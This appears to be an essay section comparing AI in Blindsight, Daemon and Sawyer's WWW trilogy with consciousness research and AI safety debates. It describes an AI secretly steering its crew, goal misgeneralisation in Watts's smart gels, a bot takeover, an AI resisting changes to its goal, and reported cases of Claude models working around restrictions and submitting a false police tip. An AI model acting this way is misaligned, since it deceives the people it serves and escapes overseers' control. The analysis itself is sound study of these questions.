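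The ship's commander, Jukka Sarasti, is a vampire, one of an extinct species of human predator that geneticists have brought back. Watts told Knych that each character illustrates a different kind of consciousness, and that vampires live in something like a permanent dream, watching themselves act without being in control. Because humans dislike taking orders from machines, Sarasti passes on orders from the ship's AI, which he calls the Captain and which talks only to him. After Sarasti dies late in the book, the Captain operates his body, and Siri wonders how many of the earlier orders were Sarasti's own. Siri also works out that the ship had turned up the sound of the scramblers' tapping so that James would hear it and think the discovery was hers.

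*My Amazon review of Peter Watts's Blindsight* (2016) quotes a passage in which the singularity has not arrived, although experts had promised it would. But the humans on *Theseus* no longer make the important decisions. Watts leaves open whether the Captain feels anything.

### The case that awareness is a costly extra

The novel ends with a Notes and References section containing 144 numbered citations. Watts told Knych that the literature is so large that a novelist can find a respectable paper to support almost anything. The citations support an argument with three premises: much skilled behaviour runs without awareness, awareness uses time and energy, and natural selection tends to remove unneeded traits that use resources. If all three are right, the most capable minds in the universe may not be conscious.

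The first premise has the most evidence behind it. In the Notes, Watts describes a conscious self that mostly receives memos from the rest of the brain, approves them and takes the credit. He cites work by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006), in which people choosing between cars with many features picked the best one more often if they solved puzzles first than if they spent the time thinking about the choice. In 2015, however, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no reliable advantage for unconscious thought in a large replication and review.

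Watts also told Knych that the brain makes decisions 7 to 10 seconds before the self becomes aware of them, which overstates the evidence. In the best-known study with delays that long, by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008), brain scans predicted which of two buttons people would press about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

His most striking example is a Toronto man whom a jury acquitted after he drove across town in his sleep and killed his mother-in-law. People do complicated things automatically on most drives home. But they learned to drive by paying close attention, and so did the sleepwalker, so unconscious skill in humans may depend on earlier conscious learning. One of the papers Watts cites to show how well the unconscious mind manages alone is about the effects of practice. This doesn't rule out a mind that learns everything unconsciously, but human habits are poor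 evidence for one.

The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Watts writes that conscious processing is slow, and that attending to one's own feelings distracts from predators and food. He compares enjoying art to the behaviour of rats in an experiment, which pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres until they starved. He also cites fruit flies bred for better learning, which lost to less clever flies when food was short. He admits that this experiment showed a disadvantage of intelligence, not of awareness.

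A bigger problem is that awareness may not use any resources of its own. If it comes with certain abilities, evolution cannot remove it and keep the abilities. Global workspace theory, a leading scientific account of consciousness, says that processes in the brain compete, and that the winner becomes conscious when its information becomes available to all the others. On that view, a brain that stopped being conscious would also lose a useful way of sharing information. Watts objected in the interview that the theory describes only computation, "electricity trickling through meat", and never explains why any of it should feel like something. That is fair, but his own theory doesn't explain what produces experience either, so he cannot know that a mind would work just as well without it.

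Watts's main philosophical source raises the same difficulty. In *Being No One* (2003), Thomas Metzinger argues that nobody has a self in the ordinary sense. The brain builds a model of the organism it belongs to but does not recognise it as a model, so there seems to be someone inside. Watts calls it the toughest book he has ever read and says he has no idea whether Metzinger is right. He took many of the novel's strange neurological conditions from it, along with the idea that the self is a kind of illusion. But Metzinger also suggests how this illusion could be useful. His "world-zero" hypothesis is that a creature that imagines many possible situations needs to experience one of them as real, or it would lose track of where it actually is. Consciousness would then have a function that a scrambler would have to perform in some other way.

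An obvious objection to the third premise is that humans are still conscious. Most people assume that evolution would have removed consciousness if it were not worth having, and Watts writes that they are probably right and that he hopes so. He calls the novel "a thought experiment" and "nothing more". But he adds that dodos could have made the same argument shortly before they died out. Selection takes time, so a trait that has survived so far is not necessarily useful.

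He also suggests that self-awareness might be a phase. Orangutans reliably recognise themselves in mirrors, while chimpanzees, which have larger brains for their size, do so only about half the time. A comparison of a few species is very weak evidence for a trend, and Watts doubts that it is a pattern. The mirror test also concerns self-awareness rather than experience, since a chimpanzee that fails it presumably still feels pain. Watts treats evidence about either one as evidence about the other. Some philosophers would defend this, because they think having an experience always involves being aware of it. Schwitzgebel lists such awareness among ten features that might be essential to consciousness, and argues that nobody can currently tell which of them are.

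Readers on LessWrong have argued about the book along similar lines. One praised the writing but called its premise dangerously wrong. This reader defined consciousness as the ability to think about oneself and one's own thinking, and accepted that complex reasoning is possible without it, but thought it far too important to leave out. The reader worried that people who believe the premise may expect powerful AI tools that never become self-aware or develop goals of their own. Another reader defended Watts for showing his sources. The first reader's objection is a good argument that self-awareness is useful, since a system that can check its own reasoning will catch more mistakes, but it has no bearing on whether such a system would feel anything.

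Watts writes that parts of *Blindsight* are also a "rejoinder" to Karl Schroeder's novel *Permanence* (2002). Schroeder suggests there that intelligent species eventually adapt so well to their surroundings that they no longer need conscious thought, and lose it. Watts's scramblers do without consciousness because it would slow them down. Watts disagreed with Schroeder at almost every step and could not work out how they had reached the same general conclusion.

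### Rorschach and language models

Since chatbots became common, many readers have seen Rorschach as a prediction of them. Classics of Science Fiction's *BLINDSIGHT by Peter Watts* recommends the novel as a reason to be more paranoid about AI. Watts told Knych that he was thinking of the Chinese room, not language models, though he enjoys getting credit for the prediction.

Rorschach resembles a language model in several ways. It learned to talk by observing human language, and it can be charming, sulky or threatening as the conversation seems to require. One of its answers follows the structure of the Gospel exchange about paying taxes to Caesar. But current models would avoid most of James's traps, because they usually ask what an unfamiliar word means and they recognize insults. If Rorschach's failures are the evidence that it does not understand, there is much less of that evidence against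 current models.

The models also learned from text by people who often describe their feelings. A model could output "I am sad" because it is sad or because sad people write such sentences, so its statements about itself are poor evidence of whether it has feelings.

Language models also lack an evolutionary history like the one in Watts's argument, since they did not descend from conscious ancestors whose awareness used up food and time. Training favours whatever improves their answers, and developers want to save computing power, but neither is a reason to think the models ever had awareness to lose. If they are unconscious, they support the premise that skill does not need awareness, but they neither support nor weaken the premise about selection. Evidence that they are conscious would count against Watts, because awareness would have appeared along with the abilities in systems that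 nobody designed to have it.

Watts has become less certain than his characters. When Knych reminded him of James's line that pattern-matching is not comprehension, Watts answered that perhaps it is, since nobody knows what comprehension consists of. He would not dismiss the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks that current models may already be conscious to some extent, and he found flat denials of this defensive and ill-informed. He still suspects that consciousness has no function. For each function it might have, he asks whether he can imagine an unconscious system doing the same job, and so far he always can, except for appreciating beauty. This is a weak test, because people can also imagine impossible things, such as a perpetual motion machine.

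Dawkins, who started Watts on this question, has since looked at AI models himself. According to the Conspicuous Cognition Podcast, he published an essay in *UnHerd* subtitled "Claude appears to be conscious".

Experts disagree widely about when AI might become conscious. Schwitzgebel cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% by 2100. In 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance at about 25% within a decade. Others, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the linguist Emily Bender, think it is far off, if it is possible at all. Schwitzgebel himself thinks that nobody knows, and that companies will have made thousands or millions of possibly conscious systems before anyone does. People would then have to decide how to treat these systems without good grounds for the decision. A mistake could mean mistreating beings that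 can suffer, or sacrificing human interests for machines that feel nothing.

### The smart gels

A system can learn the wrong thing without being conscious, and Watts had written about this before *Blindsight*. In *Starfish* (1999) and its sequel *Maelstrom* (2001), people use "smart gels", slabs of cultured neurons, to run machinery and to filter an internet overrun by self-evolving malware. They train the gels by reward and punishment and cannot see what the gels have learned. One gel ran the ventilation in a London Underground station and turned on the fans when passengers arrived. It was relying on a clock on the wall, not on the passengers themselves, so when vandals smashed the clock, people suffocated. The gels that filter the internet learn to prefer simple systems to complex ones, because their job is to protect simple files from complicated malware. The authorities then rely on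 gels to help contain βehemoth, a primitive microbe from the sea floor that threatens most other life on Earth. The gels favour the microbe, because it is simpler than everything it would replace. AI researchers now call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. A system behaves well in training because the intended goal and some other goal lead to the same actions there, and its makers find out which goal it learned only when the two lead to different actions.

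## A simple program and an emergent mind, in Daemon and the WWW trilogy

Watts's smart gels are dangerous because nobody knows what they have learned. The program that takes power in Daniel Suarez's *Daemon* is narrow AI, software that does particular tasks without general intelligence or awareness. It has learned nothing, and at first it only follows rules that its designer wrote before he died. Robert J. Sawyer's WWW trilogy is about a conscious mind that nobody designed, and Sawyer thought people might be safe with it.

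Suarez was a software consultant to large companies. He self-published *Daemon* in December 2006 under the name Leinad Zeraus, his name spelled backwards. Dutton reissued it in January 2009 and published the sequel, *Freedom™*, a year later.

### How the Daemon works

In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background and acts at set times or when certain events happen. Matthew Sobol, a rich game designer with brain cancer, leaves behind a daemon that scans the news for reports of his death. When it finds them, it sets off traps that kill former colleagues who know how it was built.

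In an interview with the journalist Frank Rieger, reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Daemon*, Suarez called the Daemon "a logic tree" that never understands the events it monitors. It posts a task, offers someone a reward or makes a threat, and then scans several public news feeds for signs that the task is done. If it finds them, it moves to the next branch. Its followers supply the eyes, ears and judgement it lacks, and they want it to survive because it rewards them.

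When Sobol dies, tens of millions of dollars leave his accounts for the Daemon to spend. The Daemon runs as thousands of copies spread across the corporate networks it has infected, so destroying some of them does it little harm. Scripts hidden in Sobol's online games pick out players with useful skills and personalities, many of them misfits. Recruits get glasses that lay a virtual world over the streets. In that world everyone's reputation is visible, and each member's rank, on a scale of 200 levels, determines what they may do.

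Some of these recruits run machine shops that turn cars and motorcycles into driverless weapons. In a video, Sobol tells company executives that the Daemon now controls their computers and will erase their data if they contact the authorities. The Daemon also has thousands of spammers murdered, which cuts spam by 80%.

Rieger doubted that one man could write and test all this. Suarez replied that Sobol had a whole company of programmers who did not know what their work was for, and that members of the network later extended it. He agreed that a real system would make all sorts of errors. He had written scenes in which the Daemon failed or left followers stuck in a hopeless loop, but he cut them because they got in the way of the story. Anyone who found out which headlines the Daemon was waiting for could also try to steer it by planting false ones. The novel is more convincing about why people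 would obey such a program than about how its rules could keep fitting events after its designer died.

### The darknet in Freedom™

In *Freedom™*, the killings turn out to be part of Sobol's plan to prepare a replacement for global capitalism, which he believed would collapse and kill billions of people. The Daemon's private network, the darknet, grows from thousands of misfits to millions of fairly ordinary people. They settle in communities such as Greeley, Iowa, where farmers raise cattle on grass and run their own wind turbines, and small workshops make electronics and tools. The old elite tries to hack the Daemon and use it to restore its own power.

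By this stage members also issue tasks, and the Daemon measures success by their votes. *A New Hegemonic Hope* (Giguère, 2013) quotes Loki, one of the Daemon's most powerful operatives, telling a government codebreaker that the darknet "is just a reflection of the people in it". Giguère sees in this a vision of technology that goes beyond any fixed plan. Suarez similarly told Rieger that the Daemon was no longer what Sobol had envisioned.

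But Suarez also described it as a reputation system that will kill anyone who tries to wreck it. Members can vote on almost everything except whether to keep the Daemon. A population that grew under that rule would contain few open opponents, so its approval is poor evidence that people chose the system freely. The book does give members good reasons to stay, since life in Greeley looks better than life outside.

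### Losing control to bots

Suarez (2008) made the argument as nonfiction on 8 August 2008, in a talk called *Daemon: Bot-mediated Reality* at the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco group that promotes long-term thinking. According to the foundation's summary, he told the audience that the takeover had already begun, so they should forget about robots enslaving humanity in a few decades. Bots, programs that act on their own, were already working out credit scores, collecting road tolls and sending spam. None was intelligent in any general sense, but like parasites, they did not have to be smart to be dangerous. In *Weak AI Will Win*, a blog post from the day after the talk, Stray took the main point to be that humanity could lose control well before anything on the internet became conscious.

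Suarez describes two dangers. The first is despotism. Businesses adopt bots because they are useful, and as more of society depends on them, the few people who own and understand them could end up making every decision that matters, even if the bots work as intended. The second is that nobody is in charge. His example was a company whose bot keeps running after the only person who knows the password has died. *Daemon* combines the two dangers, because Sobol is a despot whose program keeps running after his death.

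Suarez's remedy was a new, encrypted network that only verified humans could enter. People would also have a few tame bots to help them and tools for spotting bots in the physical world. This is close to the darknet in his novels, except that the Daemon decides who gets into the darknet.

Such a network would keep out spam programs, at least for a while. It would not do much about a bank's credit-scoring software, which affects people whether or not they share a network with it. Verification has also become less useful since 2008, because a verified human can now paste in text that a language model wrote. Whoever checks that users are human would also hold the kind of concentrated power that worried Suarez.

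He was also thinking of programs that do what someone told them. Sobol wrote the Daemon's rules, so when it kills people it is carrying out his plan. Companies train the agents of 2026 on huge amounts of text and then on tasks, and nobody writes down what an agent will do in each situation. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that in most cases they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

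In July, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, where it was marked as spam. Fortune covered the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Nobody had planned the tip, so the case has no equivalent of Sobol. The delay supports Suarez's view that automated systems can act on the world without anyone noticing. But Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and nobody in *Daemon* could have cut off Sobol's program that way.

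### Has most of Daemon come true?

The blog post *Daemon* (2026) estimates that "about 90%" of the novel has come true. It compares the Daemon's news trigger to the scheduled jobs that people now give to software agents, and its driverless vehicles to Teslas and walking robots. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon have used wifi signals to work out people's poses. The best match to the novel is RentAHuman.ai, a site that opened in January 2026 to let AI agents hire people for physical tasks. More than 40,000 people registered within days, but that doesn't mean they were hired.

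Several of these were hardly predictions. According to an announcement for his Microsoft talk on *Daemon*, Suarez said that all the technology in the book was accurate and already in use. He exaggerated, but scheduled programs were decades old, and five driverless vehicles had finished a 132-mile desert course in 2005, the year before the book came out. The blogger, however, calls such vehicles "pure fiction" in 2006.

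The 90% figure also isn't based on any count. The post lists devices that now exist, but its missing 10% includes the single coordinated system, the armed cars and the successful new communities, which make up most of the plot. Suarez was right that someone could assemble many of the parts, and that people would sign up to do jobs assigned by software. No program has used those parts to take over thousands of companies, let alone replace an economy.

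### How Webmind wakes up

Webmind, Sawyer's machine, also gets rid of the world's spam, but without killing anyone. The main characters of *Wake* (2009), *Watch* (2010) and *Wonder* (2011) are Webmind and Caitlin Decter, a blind, mathematically gifted fifteen-year-old who has moved from Texas to Waterloo, Ontario.

Data crosses the internet in small packets. Each packet carries a counter that every router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. In *Wake*, the counters on some faulty packets never reach zero, so billions of these packets keep circulating. They behave like a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell switches on or off depending on its neighbours. Simple rules like these can produce complicated patterns, and in the novel the patterns eventually become a mind.

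Caitlin's eyes work, but her brain cannot read their signals. An experimental implant sends the signals to servers in Japan, which decode them and send them back. As a side effect, she can see the structure of the web, including a flickering background made of the lost packets. She and the implant's inventor test whether the flicker means anything. One test is Zipf's law, which holds that the *n*th most common word in a language turns up about 1/*n* as often as the most common one:

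f(n) ≈ f(1)/n, so log f(n) ≈ log f(1) − log n

On a graph with logarithmic scales, this gives a straight line with a slope of −1, and the flicker passes the test. Passing is weak evidence of a mind, because random typing gives nearly the same line if each space ends a word, as the psychologist George Miller showed in 1957.

The SF Encyclopedia's *Sawyer, Robert J* traces the awakening to the ideas of the psychologist Julian Jaynes. Jaynes argued in a 1976 book, *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind*, that people were not conscious in the modern sense until about 3,000 years ago. He thought that one half of the brain gave orders, which the other half heard as the voices of gods, and that consciousness appeared when this arrangement broke down. In *Wake*, the Chinese government kills 10,000 peasants to contain an outbreak of bird flu and cuts the country off from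 the internet to hide it. The cutoff splits the half-formed mind in two, and each part notices something that is not itself. Jaynes's history is very speculative, but the plot relies only on the idea that a mind might discover itself by meeting another.

Sawyer told Reactor in 2009 that he had started from the common belief that any sufficiently complex system becomes conscious, but grew more sceptical the more he read. He threw out large parts of the manuscript because he did not believe them, and the book took four years. He also wanted to show the awakening directly, in the first person, which is close to the story that Campbell had told Vinge nobody could write. *Posthuman in Waterloo* (2013), a review in the journal *Canadian Literature*, found the result unconvincing because the newborn Webmind has full command of language and uses complex concepts to explain that it does not understand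 them.

Sawyer modelled the next part on Helen Keller and her teacher Annie Sullivan. Caitlin helps Webmind make contact with the world, and it then absorbs everything on the web. In *Watch*, a secret division of the US National Security Agency finds Webmind and tries to destroy it. The division's reasoning comes from the Pandora Protocol, which Colonel Peyton Hume helped to write. According to this document, an emergent AI may improve from one moment to the next until nobody can contain it, so if people cannot isolate it at once, "terminating the intelligence is the only safe option". Webmind, Caitlin and her parents defeat the attack.

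The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, complained in April 2011 that the first two books make Hume too much of a trigger-happy soldier, because sensible people could find the protocol persuasive. The protocol's timing, at least, makes sense, because if a mind will soon be too strong to stop, waiting to see whether it is friendly means losing the chance to stop it. But the protocol would destroy harmless and dangerous minds alike.

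### Sawyer's case for a kind superintelligence

Sawyer had earlier been less hopeful. The Walrus found a newspaper article from 2000 in which he called thinking computers a real threat to human survival and concluded that superhuman AI was too dangerous to pursue. By 2011 he was on two advisory boards of the Lifeboat Foundation, which was concerned with such threats and had raised $2,010 for its AI safety fund.

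Sawyer still expected superintelligence. In Locus' *Robert J. Sawyer* (2011), he reasoned that unless there is something magical about human intelligence, people will eventually reproduce it in another material and then exceed it. In the trilogy, he explores whether people could live with the result and remain recognisably human.

Sawyer gave his main argument in *Robert J. Sawyer*, a 2010 interview with Nick DiChario for *Philosophy Now*. He argued that most human nastiness comes from evolution. Genes spread when they helped their carriers beat rivals, and even human altruism may be given in expectation of a return. A mind that emerged spontaneously would have no such ancestors and no drive to reproduce, so it might be capable of real altruism, and people might survive it with their dignity intact. "I don't say we will, but we might," he added. Webmind makes the same case for itself at the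 end of *Watch*.

This is a good argument against the robots of *The Terminator*, which hate and dominate as people do. But it is incomplete as an argument for kindness, because kindness also evolved. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and so did people whom others trusted. If Webmind missed the evolution that made humans both cruel and caring, Sawyer gives no reason why it should lack only the cruelty.

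Webmind learns from human writing, as real language models do, and that could give it another source of good values. But human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, and a mind can understand people's values without sharing them.

### Friendly AI

The singularitarians had dealt with this question eight years before *Wake*. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) made the first half of Sawyer's argument, that evolution added selfishness to minds and an AI would not have it unless someone put it there. If somebody punched an AI, it would feel no urge to punch back. But by the same reasoning, an AI would also lack good qualities unless someone put them there. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, compares complex human traits to pizzas, which do not grow on palm trees, and warns that people who assume an AI will be kind won't do the work of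 making it so.

A natural reply is that cooperation pays, so any intelligent mind would discover it. Caitlin reads up on game theory in *Watch*, and a standard example shows how far this goes. Suppose two parties earn 3 points each in every round that they cooperate. One that cheats gets 5 points once, and after that they fight and earn 1 point a round. If the chance of another round is always *p*, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

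3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p), which gives p ≥ 1/2.

So two selfish players will cooperate if they are likely enough to meet again. But if one becomes so strong that the other cannot fight back, the stronger player can take 5 points every round, which is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating, whatever *p* is.

Yudkowsky made the same point without the numbers. Any AI, even one whose only goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake, would see the use of allies while humans could still help or hurt it. But friendship that continues when it is no longer useful does not follow from intelligence, so someone has to build it in.

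Yudkowsky once expected his "Powers" to be good because they were wise, but he says in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on Read the Sequences, that he was wrong. Sawyer relied instead on the mind having no ancestors. Both arguments leave out how the mind comes to care about people.

Building it in is harder than giving orders. KurzweilAI's example is an AI in a car factory whose one fixed goal is to paint cars green. If the factory switches to red, the AI will resist any change to its goal, because with a new goal it would paint fewer green cars. The proposed solution is for the AI to treat its goals as its best guess at what the programmers meant, so that it takes a correction as useful information rather than a threat. According to the article, this would take little effort compared with building AI at all. That was far too optimistic, since companies in 2026 have built very capable models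 and still cannot reliably stop them from working around restrictions.

Webmind pledges to increase the "net happiness of the human race", but a net total can go up while some people become miserable. The Lifeboat Foundation had a cruder example, an AI that wipes out malaria by wiping out all mammals. Sawyer's argument about evolution doesn't rule out a mistake like that, because an AI could make it without malice.

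Evolution might also shape AI systems. *The Selfish Machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that competition between companies and between armies already puts AI systems under natural selection. Those that grab and keep resources would then spread, much as Raemon expected in a slow takeoff. Webmind escapes this because, unlike any AI company's model, it has no competitors.

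Sawyer takes up some of these worries in the books. In *Watch*, Webmind watches strangers online urge a girl to kill herself and does nothing. Shelf Reflections (2011), a review of *Wonder*, describes how a part of Webmind, cut off from the rest and lacking its morals and emotions, later drives someone to suicide, apparently out of curiosity. If kindness came simply from having no evolutionary past, the severed part should have been kind too. Its behaviour fits Yudkowsky's view better, since the whole Webmind seems to have something the fragment lacks.

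Sawyer gave his best reply in *Robert J. Sawyer*, an August 2010 interview in Lightspeed. Asked whether any future AI would be benign, he said it would be foolish to think so. But fiction had treated disaster as certain, and he thought that without a "positive blueprint" as an alternative, this prediction would be self-fulfilling. Hume shows how that could happen. People who are sure that a new mind is hostile will attack it, which gives it a reason to defend itself. Their expectation could decide the outcome for a mind like Webmind, which could have become either benign or hostile, but it would make no difference for the AI that paints cars green.

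"Blueprint" also overstates what these books offer. Webmind appears by accident, so readers learn how they might treat a friendly superintelligence but not how to make one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was working on how to make one. A different organisation, the Machine Intelligence Foundation for Rights and Ethics, cared more about how to treat one, and later gave the trilogy its Media Award. According to the fan news site File 770, the award is for the best portrayal of humans and machines thriving "in a cooperative peer relationship". The trilogy shows cooperation, but Webmind is a peer only briefly. By the time the government attacks it in the second book, it has read the whole web, and people depend on its goodwill much more than it depends on theirs.
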